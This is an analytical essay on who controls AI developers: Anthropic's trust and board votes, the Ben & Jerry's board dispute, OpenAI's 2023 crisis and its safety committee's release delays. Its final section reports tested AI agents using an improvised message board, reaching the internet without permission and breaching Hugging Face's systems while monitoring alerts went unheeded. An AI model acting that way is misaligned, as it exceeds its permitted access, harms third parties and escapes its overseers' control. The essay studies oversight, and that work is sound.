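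For certain major transactions, the trust had only a right to five days' notice, and these did not include a change in the company's public benefit. A table in Fried and Reiter's paper lists a trust veto over changes to the public benefit, but their discussion of the charter describes no such right. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly. A merger or a charter amendment normally needs the board's approval, so the trust's four directors can block either by voting against it together.

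Five days could be long enough for the trustees to replace a director who was about to vote for a bad merger, if they already had a candidate. The five days would be much less useful if the board had already approved the merger and signed the agreement.

If the trustees believe that an unreleased model is too dangerous, they cannot forbid the release themselves. They can ask their directors to bring it before the board, where four votes are enough to delay the release or to order more tests, which a veto could not do. If one of the four disagrees, the trust can replace that director and try again, but the model may be on sale by then. The trust's power over the chief executive is also indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the company's filing that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, though a board majority ordinarily could.

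The default quorum is four, so the three directors the trust did not elect cannot hold a meeting without at least one of the trust's directors. But if two of the trust's directors miss a meeting, those three can outvote the two who attend.

The trust could in principle obtain a real veto. It is a stockholder, so section 122(18) of the Delaware Code would let Anthropic promise by contract not to release high-risk models without the trust's approval. The trust's directors might have the votes to approve that contract. Other stockholders could object that the trust, as a controlling stockholder, was using its directors to enlarge its own power. But the trust has no financial interest in the contract, which would help it in court.

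### The 61% rule

The charter from before the listing limited what the trust's majority could do. On matters named in an agreement with investors, the board might need the vote of a director elected by certain preferred stockholders, or else the votes of at least 61% of the directors in office. Anthropic did not publish the agreement, so outsiders could not tell which matters it named.

Four of seven votes is 57%, so reaching 61% takes five. The table assumes that all seven directors attend and that a listed matter also needs an ordinary majority.

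| Directors in favour | Ordinary decision | Listed matter |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's four | Passes | Fails |
| The trust's four and any one other | Passes | Passes |
| The other three | Fails | Fails |
| The other three and one of the trust's four | Passes | Passes, because the preferred holders' director agrees |

If the trust's directors voted together, they could block anything that came to the board, but they needed an ally to approve a listed matter. The other side also needed an ally, and if the preferred holders' director was in favour, it did not need a fifth vote. Enlarging the board would not have helped the trust, because five directors of nine, or six of eleven, are also one vote short of 61%.

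Fried and Reiter point out that the list could in theory have covered every major decision, leaving the trust's directors with only blocking rights. Those rights would have let them stop a release that needed a board vote. But if replacing the chief executive was a listed matter, as it often is in venture agreements, they could not have removed a reckless one on their own, and one of their three possible allies was the chief executive himself.

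### Which directors the trust elected

This calculation treats the trust's four directors as a group, but accounts differ on who they were. The natural guess is the four who neither founded Anthropic nor came from one of its investors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a software executive; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

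Fried and Reiter give a different list for April 2026. It includes Hastings, Kreps and Narasimhan, but the fourth name is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. They place Liddell and Dario Amodei in the two seats that common stockholders filled, and Yasmin Razavi, a venture investor, in the preferred holders' seat. The charter is consistent with either list because it defines the seats without naming who holds them. Fried and Reiter's list is probably the right one for that date, because they match each person to a seat.

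Whether Daniela Amodei or Liddell holds one of the trust's seats could decide a close vote. If she holds it, only three of the trust's directors are independent of management. A model release backed by both Amodeis, Liddell and Razavi would then pass by four votes to three, unless the trust replaced her first. If Liddell holds the seat, the trust has four outsiders, who could stop the release by themselves.

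### What changed when Anthropic listed

The listing left the trust with four of seven board seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It also gave the seven founders a matching instrument, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which they hold through Founder LLC. The table draws mainly on NDTV Profit's account, Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026), and thezvi's close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the form that American companies file before listing).

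| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of directors | The filing allows for an end, to keep "long-term flexibility" |
| F | The founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors | When fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | When Class F ends |
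| A | The public, and most earlier holders | The other 49.9% of general votes | No end date |
| N | Amazon, Google and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |

Investors lost the most in this arrangement. Before the listing, they and the other stockholders filled three seats. Now the founders can fill all three, so they and the trust together choose the whole board. Vonk quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

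Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority decides. Four of the seven founders can therefore control every general vote, and if four left, two of the remaining three could. This spreads power more widely than a structure built around one founder, but all seven come from management, whose decisions the trust is meant to check.

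The trust may not be able to freely choose all four of its directors. According to thezvi, one of the Class T seats is "trickier" than the rest. If the founders had any say over who filled that seat, the trust would freely choose only three of the seven directors, who could be outvoted whenever the founders united the other four.

The 61% rule is very unlikely to have survived in its old form, because it relied on a director elected by preferred stockholders, and the five classes of stock are now all common stock. Anthropic could have written a new supermajority or special quorum into its charter, but NDTV Profit mentions neither. If the charter has neither, the listing has made the trust's directors stronger, since four votes would now be enough for decisions that once needed five votes or an investor's agreement.

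Anthropic has also set up a safety and risk committee of the board. Its members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report republished by KSL. Fried and Reiter list only one of them as elected by the trust. Press reports do not mention the committee having a power to halt releases like that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Even if it had such a power, the full board could probably take it away unless the charter protected it.

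Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its managers, on the nominating committee. The trust still elects its own directors, but Amodei now helps vet candidates for the board that supervises her and other managers.

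The listing lowers the stake shareholders need to sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit, from 2% of the company to $2 million in shares, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A charity that cared about safety could buy that many, but so could an investor angry about a delayed release. Neither would win easily, because Delaware's standard for such decisions is lenient toward directors. The company also warns investors in its filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, so anyone who bought shares afterwards can't easily claim to be surprised.

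The other pressure on a board that wants to refuse a release is financial. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a private sale of shares brought in about $105 billion more. The Tech Portal puts its purchase commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. The company could therefore pay the first year's commitments about three times over without raising more from investors. For now, it is far more secure than the start-up in Weiss's example, whose investor could close it by withholding the next payment. But it would have trouble paying the remaining $826 billion if the board held back several models in a row.

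### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's stockholder override has existed since the trust began. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who advised on the design, call it a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees, and say the required majority grows over time.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

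Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, has argued that the failsafe might make the trust powerless. He wrote that outsiders could not assess the failsafe without knowing its threshold, and that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach it. He asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let someone he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns. He also wanted the company to promise to announce important changes to the trust promptly.

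Stein-Perlman later obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes its contents. The trust was to gain its seats in stages, each triggered by a date or by the amount of money Anthropic had raised. One stage depended on the board determining that the total had reached $6 billion. The directors who were about to lose their majority therefore had some control over the timing, although the fixed dates limited how long they could delay.

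Which of the two readings is right depends on the share of voting stock needed to end the trust, which Anthropic kept private for years. Outside accounts have put it at 85%, while Fried and Reiter call it unspecified. At 85%, anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes could protect the trust. In early 2026, the seven founders each owned a little under 2% of the company, or about 13% together. If Amazon's and Google's shares carried no votes then, as is the case now, the founders' share of the voting stock was larger and may have passed 15%. In that case, investors would have needed at least one founder's help to end the trust. Stein-Perlman's worry was reasonable given what he could see, but it would be much weaker if the 85% figure was correct.

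It is unclear whether the 85% threshold still applies after the listing. If it does, and if it counts general votes, the founders' 50.1% is more than enough to block an override. To reach 85%, the founders would also need about 70% of the Class A votes. Some of those would come from their own Class A shares, which numbered roughly 1.7 billion at the end of September, counting some stock options.

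thezvi describes a different route, in which the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, the override has moved from the investors to the people who run the company and work there. The designers' justification fits this version poorly, since they presented the failsafe as protection for stockholders. It also changes the critics' case. Amazon and Google no longer matter, but a chief executive who wanted to release a model against the trust's wishes could ask fellow founders and staff to remove the obstacle. OpenAI's staff supported their chief executive against a safety-minded board in 2023.

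Class E reduces this danger somewhat. An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff who have given up the most money have the most say. They may still want the company to grow, because their pledged shares would then do more good. Pledging also doesn't correct their tendency to believe in the models they have built.

The balance will shift again when fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC. Their extra votes will then pass to ordinary shareholders, and Class E will disappear. KSL reports that the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some directors in any one year. A hostile buyer could eventually win the seats that ordinary shareholders fill, but those seats are a minority as long as Class T exists. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on,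 but thinks it looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

Class T stock may not last. Anthropic's filing discusses what would happen if the stock ceased to exist or if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these offer little protection because they give nobody a veto. A safety stakeholder in the trust's position would want the charter to allow Class T to end only with the trustees' consent or after long public notice.

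### Developers without a safety stakeholder

Anthropic's trust may be weaker than a veto holder, but several of its competitors have no comparable body. At Meta, founder Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Other shareholders can put forward proposals on safety, but he can defeat them alone. The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body, can make binding decisions on whether individual posts are removed or kept, but it has no power to stop the release of an AI model.

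SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026. SpaceX's stock market listing in June concentrated power in Elon Musk, its chief executive. xAI started as a Nevada public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. No outside safety party is known to hold a consent right at either company.

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are private, so they do not have to publish the agreements that would show whether safety stakeholders hold veto or consent rights. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, says its business model shields safety work from short-term commercial pressure. It has not announced any trust, nonprofit or committee that could enforce that protection against its managers or investors.

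Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is a public benefit corporation. Press reports in 2025 said that Murati had one more vote on its board than the number of directors. On a board of five, she would have six votes and the other directors would have four in total. Delaware's rule on weighted votes could be used to give a safety director a veto, but on the reported terms it would let Murati, the chief executive, overrule all the other directors.

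## Case histories: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI in 2023 and Google DeepMind

The governing documents of OpenAI and Anthropic are recent, so the best evidence of how such terms work in a dispute comes from older cases. Ben & Jerry's had a written veto to protect its social mission, and its owners got around it in several ways. OpenAI's board controlled the whole company in 2023, so it did not need a veto, but it still lost the dispute. The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for legal independence and never got it.

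### The Ben & Jerry's veto

When Unilever bid for Ben & Jerry's in 2000, its lawyers designed a board that would set the offer apart from rival bids. Unilever became the only shareholder but filled just two of the eleven seats, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever promised to remove a Class I director only if a majority of that class asked in writing. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a plaintiffs' brief in the current lawsuit, quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

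The veto covered new products, product standards, marketing, and the licensing or other use of the trademark. A majority of the board could stop the chief executive from acting in any of these areas if it reasonably judged the action inconsistent with the "Essential Integrity of the Brand". The merger agreement also stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to an injunction.

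Unilever kept all other powers, including control of finances and operations. It could also replace the chief executive after consulting a committee of the Ben & Jerry's board in good faith. Fried and Reiter point out that the board had only the powers the documents expressly gave it. The directors therefore had a broad right to refuse but almost no staff or money of their own.

For about twenty years this was enough. According to the plaintiffs' brief, the directors kept genetically modified ingredients out of the ice cream and resisted cheaper recipes. At times they considered suing Unilever, but the public heard little about it.

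### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and his territory included the West Bank. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. That October an amendment removed the occupied territories from his licence, but Zinger kept selling there. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they are, so he could hardly sell in Tel Aviv but not in the settlements.

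In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to this and told NBC so. They could refuse a licence, but they didn't control the company's website and had no power to find another licensee or work out a lawful way of leaving only part of the market.

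Fried and Reiter object that the directors exceeded their mission, which had historically focused on matters like sustainability and charity and which the company's articles called "nonpartisan". The plaintiffs reply that a licensing agreement from the merger required the board's consent before anyone launched the ice cream in a country engaged in significant human rights abuses. The clause shows that human rights were among the board's concerns, but it covered launches, and Zinger had been selling the ice cream for decades. In 2000 Ben & Jerry's had also agreed to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel.

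Fried and Reiter also say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value very quickly. That figure probably overstates the cost of the boycott, because Unilever published disappointing results around the same time, and the headline of the news story they cite attributes the fall to commodity prices. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, which is better evidence of harm. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares.

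Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories. This made him an owner instead of a licensee, so he could sell there indefinitely without needing Ben & Jerry's consent to renew. The board's veto covered "any action by the CEO", but Unilever made the transfer itself.

The directors sued on July 5, after the deal had closed. They asked for an injunction, a remedy the merger agreement provided for, but the judge thought the feared damage to the brand too speculative. A stronger clause would have forbidden Unilever and its subsidiaries to transfer any brand rights without the board's written consent, and required perhaps thirty days' notice so that the directors could sue before the deal closed.

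In a separate suit, Unilever's shareholders complained that the company should have told them about a resolution the Ben & Jerry's board passed in July 2020. According to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*, Judge Lorna Schofield held that Unilever had no such duty, because it kept operational control over whether to carry the resolution out. Her ruling concerned disclosure and did not decide the extent of the board's veto. But a safety board that resolved to withdraw a model already on sale would likewise depend on managers to carry out its decision if they controlled the servers.

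### A settlement and a second lawsuit

Unilever and the directors settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million, in two instalments, to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. A later amendment added $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise help the farmers who grow them.

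The settlement gave Unilever its own veto over Mittal's choices, though it could not unreasonably withhold consent. It rejected her first two choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors sued again that November, after Unilever had rejected two more. They also alleged that it had blocked four statements about Gaza, and later added that it had stopped posts critical of Donald Trump.

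The chief executive, Dave Stever, had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than thirty years and often sided with the directors. The plaintiffs say that in March 2025 Unilever announced it would replace him and gave the board four days to respond. Unilever says it tried to consult the directors but they would not engage. Either way, the documents required only consultation. A safety stakeholder that depends on a friendly chief executive needs a say in that person's dismissal, because a successor may stop sending information to the board.

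### The spin-off and the empty board

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which separated from it on December 6, 2025. Unilever kept a stake of just under 20%. In mid-December, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to bar independent directors from serving more than nine years, counting years already served. This disqualified Mittal at once and two of her colleagues by the end of the year.

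Magnum also told the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the board's eight members had left by late January, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever. The plaintiffs say that Magnum refused to seat a new director, Chris Miller, days after its chief executive had welcomed him, and changed the quorum so that the board could meet without any independent director.

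Unilever had promised in the merger agreement not to remove directors unless their colleagues requested it. Magnum says its changes were "wholly aligned" with that agreement (quoted in Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). It argues that a sole shareholder may adopt eligibility rules and that the directors failed to meet the ones it adopted. The agreement does bar "ineligible" directors, so it allowed for some rules of this kind. But it set no limit on total service, and a promise not to remove directors protects them very little if the owner can disqualify them.

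The drafters could have closed this gap with one sentence that treated disqualification, a new term limit or a refusal to seat a nominee as a removal, and required the Class I directors' consent to any bylaw on eligibility or quorum. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit are better protected because, unlike the Class I directors, each owns shares with special voting rights set out in the charter.

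### Who may sue for the company

On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the plaintiffs' ten claims and part of an eighth. The directors had sued on behalf of Ben & Jerry's because the company was a party to the merger agreement and the board was not. Castel ruled that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

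He acknowledged that this limit was "in tension" with the authority the same agreement gave the board. The injunction clause named Ben & Jerry's as the beneficiary, so the people whose veto it protected could not invoke it. The plaintiffs had warned that if they could not sue for Ben & Jerry's, only its owner or the chief executive whom the owner appointed could, and that neither was likely to.

Two claims in the case survive fully intact, both over missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The former directors can also still challenge the new eligibility rules. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant. Mittal has separately sued Unilever for defamation over the company's claims of financial misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*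 (2026).

Giving the Class I directors their own right to sue would have avoided the August ruling on standing, but they would also have needed money to use it. In Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026), the co-founder Ben Cohen says that court is "a difficult playing field" against a much larger opponent with unlimited funds for lawyers. He has called for a boycott of Ben & Jerry's, and has threatened to extend it to Magnum's other products unless Magnum sells the company to investors who share its founding mission.

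### Six directors and four votes

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fully controlled the for-profit company, so its directors had none of these problems of authority. The company had warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Sutskever and the three outsiders held a video call on Thursday, November 16, and voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board.

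Altman learned of his firing at noon on Friday, on another call. Brockman later wrote that Sutskever had texted Altman the night before to arrange that call, and that Brockman himself was told only after Altman. On this account, neither man had a chance to argue or vote.

Sutskever described the preparations for removing Altman in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the three outside directors. He had considered the removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left earlier in 2023, and the board had not replaced them before the vote. On a nine-member board, the four votes to remove Altman would have been one short of a majority.

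Four of the six directors were exactly enough, though the procedure mattered. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation made the directors the nonprofit's only "members", with the exclusive right to elect and remove one another, so the same six people could act either as a board or as members, under different rules. The table assumes a six-seat board and Delaware's default rules, which a nonprofit's own documents can change.

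| Decision | Who takes it | Votes needed | Could the four do it without telling Altman and Brockman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive at a special meeting | The board | Three, if only four attend | No, because every director must have notice |
| Dismiss the chief executive in writing | The board | All six | No |
| Remove Altman and Brockman as directors | The members | Four | Yes, in writing, with notice afterwards |
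| Dismiss the chief executive in writing after those removals | The four directors left | All four | Yes |

If the four first removed their two colleagues as members and then signed a dismissal as the only remaining directors, their decision was probably valid. If they relied on the video call alone, Altman could have argued that the decision was void, as Delaware judges have ruled in cases about other secret special meetings. The seats left empty in 2023 might have given him a second argument, because a board that still had nine seats would have needed five directors for a quorum.

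No court ruled on Altman's removal. OpenAI's next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and the firm concluded in March 2024 that the four directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns.

### How the decision came undone

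Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. It announced that it still supported OpenAI and its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, but in private it pressed for Altman's return. Other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return.

OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board over the weekend. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but it gave hundreds of employees no reason to stay.

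On Sunday, November 19, the board refused to take Altman back and hired Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new AI research team.

This offer made a threat to resign more powerful. Employees who quit usually have to find new jobs one by one, and a company can survive losing some of them. Here, a single employer that already ran OpenAI's servers was ready to hire the whole staff. On Monday, about nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part.

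Sutskever's change of mind also weakened the board's legal position. If the board had six seats, its quorum was still four by default after it removed two directors, so all four remaining directors had to attend. Had Sutskever stopped coming, the other three could not have held a valid meeting until they filled an empty seat.

On November 22 OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on the board and two new directors joined, while the other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left. Altman made some concessions. He agreed to an investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

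### What other clauses could have done at OpenAI

Stricter notice and voting rules would mostly have helped Altman. Ten days' notice would have given him time to organise investors and staff before the vote, and a requirement of five votes would have prevented his dismissal. But notice might also have helped the directors by forcing them to set out their evidence and find a permanent successor before they acted.

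OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could have protected the board's decision by guaranteeing computing power for a year after any change of chief executive and barring Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff as a group during that year. Such terms would have been hard to get in 2019, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's money. A court might also have scrutinized the hiring ban, since competition law restricts agreements between companies not to hire each other's workers.

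A narrower power, a consent right over releases, might have been even more useful. The directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release only afterwards. With this right, they could have demanded the test results and delayed one product, and it seems very unlikely that 700 people would have resigned over a month's delay. But the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, so it would also have needed an independent source of information.

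### DeepMind's long negotiation

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, at SpaceX. Google never published a list of the board's members.

The two companies may also have signed a stronger document at the time of the sale. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's *1843* magazine in 2019 that an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. If the report is right, the board's main power would begin only when the technology existed and someone had decided that it did. Until then, the agreement would have given the board little to refuse.

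The founders later also asked for a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks after years, and that Hassabis had told staff in April. A review board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

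By then the founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the company and paid for its research. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left behind the computers, most of the money and the work.

DeepMind's founders had been in a much stronger bargaining position in 2014, when Facebook also wanted to buy the company. DeepMind was an English company, so before selling they could have created a single special share, with a veto written into the articles of association, and given it to an independent trust. Google might have paid less or abandoned the purchase. The veto would also have had to keep applying if the research moved outside the original company. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, so a right attached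 only to the original English company could have protected very little.

### Rival readings

Fried and Reiter describe Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI as "double trouble" for investors and the mission. They doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors answerable to people with money at risk. That is probably true, but ordinary directors would have been much less likely to put the mission first, which is why both companies had directors who did not answer to investors.

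The label fits Ben & Jerry's better than OpenAI, where it depends partly on the departures of Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's most safety-minded researchers. But both had signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and both later founded companies worth billions of dollars, so they may have had other reasons to leave. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the directors' real motives, in either case, may have had little to do with the mission.

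*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), by contrast, argues that the Ben & Jerry's board was surprisingly resilient. In its view, control over who sat on the board protected the mission far better than Unilever's contractual promises did, while general veto rights and mission statements offered little practical protection. It considers the sale of the company the deeper mistake. Magnum emptied the board a few months after the article appeared, which weakens the claim that board control protected the mission and supports the claim that the sale was a mistake. But the directors had kept their seats for 25 years, much longer than most people would expect when an owner disliked the board.

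Toner and McCauley drew a third lesson from their own defeat. They argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that even a board designed to resist the profit motive could not do so reliably, so AI companies cannot govern themselves and governments must regulate them. They did not accept that the board had been too powerful.

All three readings rest on cases in which nobody formally refused consent to the release of a dangerous model, the situation that matters most here. OpenAI staff who revolted over the firing of a popular chief executive might have accepted a refusal backed by alarming test results. The judge who found harm to the Ben & Jerry's brand speculative might take a threat to public safety more seriously. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been safer without Altman, or whether an independent DeepMind would have had the money to keep up with its rivals.

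The cases are also a poor guide to which form of veto works best, because so much else differed between them. Ben & Jerry's directors had narrow powers over a profitable business, OpenAI's had full control of a company that depended on outside money, and DeepMind's founders were employees of the owner they hoped to restrain. If Castel or a higher court rules on the eligibility claim in the Ben & Jerry's litigation, drafters will have a judgment on whether an owner can disqualify directors it promised not to remove.

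## What is known of these powers in use since 2025

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has formally asked the company at least twice to delay a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified to this on May 12, 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. His testimony is the best public evidence so far that a safety stakeholder at a frontier developer has used a power over releases.

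### Two formal delays

Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said that besides the two formal requests, the committee had often asked for more information or data before its final review, and that some of those requests had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

Outsiders don't know which models he meant, what worried the committee, when it asked for the delays or how long they lasted. The committee gained its power to delay releases in September 2024, more than a year before the restructuring put that power into a contract, so both requests may have come before the contract.

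The committee could have used its powers on almost any grounds. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that it looks at far more than existential dangers, and Fortune (2025) gives as examples technology that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction and a chatbot that damages its users' mental health. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general define "safety and security issues" to include every action and decision of the committee's members, so a subject seems to count as a safety issue once the committee acts on it.

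Kolter's remark about information requests may be more informative than the two formal delays. A request can delay a release only if the company waits for the answer, which suggests that managers do not normally release a major model until the SSC has finished its review. That is the stronger of the two possible readings of the SSC's "effective approval right". But managers may wait out of habit, and the unpublished contract may not require them to.

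The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers may accept the committee's authority, or the delays may have been too short to contest. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work in a case where OpenAI was a defendant. Even if his testimony is accurate, it omits how many models the committee reviewed. Two delays in five reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in fifty might suggest a relaxed one or that the other forty-eight models were safe. Not For Private Gain counts OpenAI as compliant with its promise that the SSC can halt releases. That seems fair, but the testimony does not show whether the committee approved a model it should have stopped.

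### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

Ten weeks after Kolter testified, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had seen warning signs for almost two months. The table combines OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Not For Private Gain's review.

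| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | AI agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | One internal team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board; they let the test continue | On-call staff |
| July 5 to 7 | After an outage, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing | The leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board |
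| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, though OpenAI had not yet linked the attack to its own models |
| July 19 to 20 | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests and to make the link | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public, and the SSC if it had not heard earlier |

The on-call staff therefore knew about the message board on June 27, but the people who led the response eight days later did not. OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post about the breach on August 26. It conceded in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and wrote in the blog post that they "should have".

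Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard any of these warnings before July 21. They seem to have stopped well below board level. Kolter's right to see what the for-profit company's directors see would not have helped if nobody had told those directors either.

Better information might not have been enough, because the committee's power to halt releases would not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the breach, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The decision to resume testing in early July most needed a second opinion. A consent right could cover that decision by requiring the committee's approval before the company restarts any test that a model has escaped from. The clause would need to define "escaped" broadly, because the people in charge that week thought they were repairing a damaged service.

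The OpenAI Foundation describes the SSC's role as governance over safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", which seems to include testing. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on when staff must report concerns, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI does not say in its blog post whether the SSC will have any part in those decisions.

State law is of little help with internal tests. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53. Not For Private Gain points out that this document mostly covers models used outside the company, whereas the older Preparedness Framework also covers models OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI risks SB 53 penalties for violating the newer, narrower document.

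### The inquiry and the slowdown

From the day of its disclosure, OpenAI said the SSC was overseeing the inquiry and getting regular briefings on new security controls. It also planned to review the results with the committee. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the committee rejected a proposal, asked for a different one or only listened.

If someone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes, the committee was overseeing an inquiry into events that included its own inaction. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation, but their task was to study how the models behaved and why, not to find out what the directors knew.

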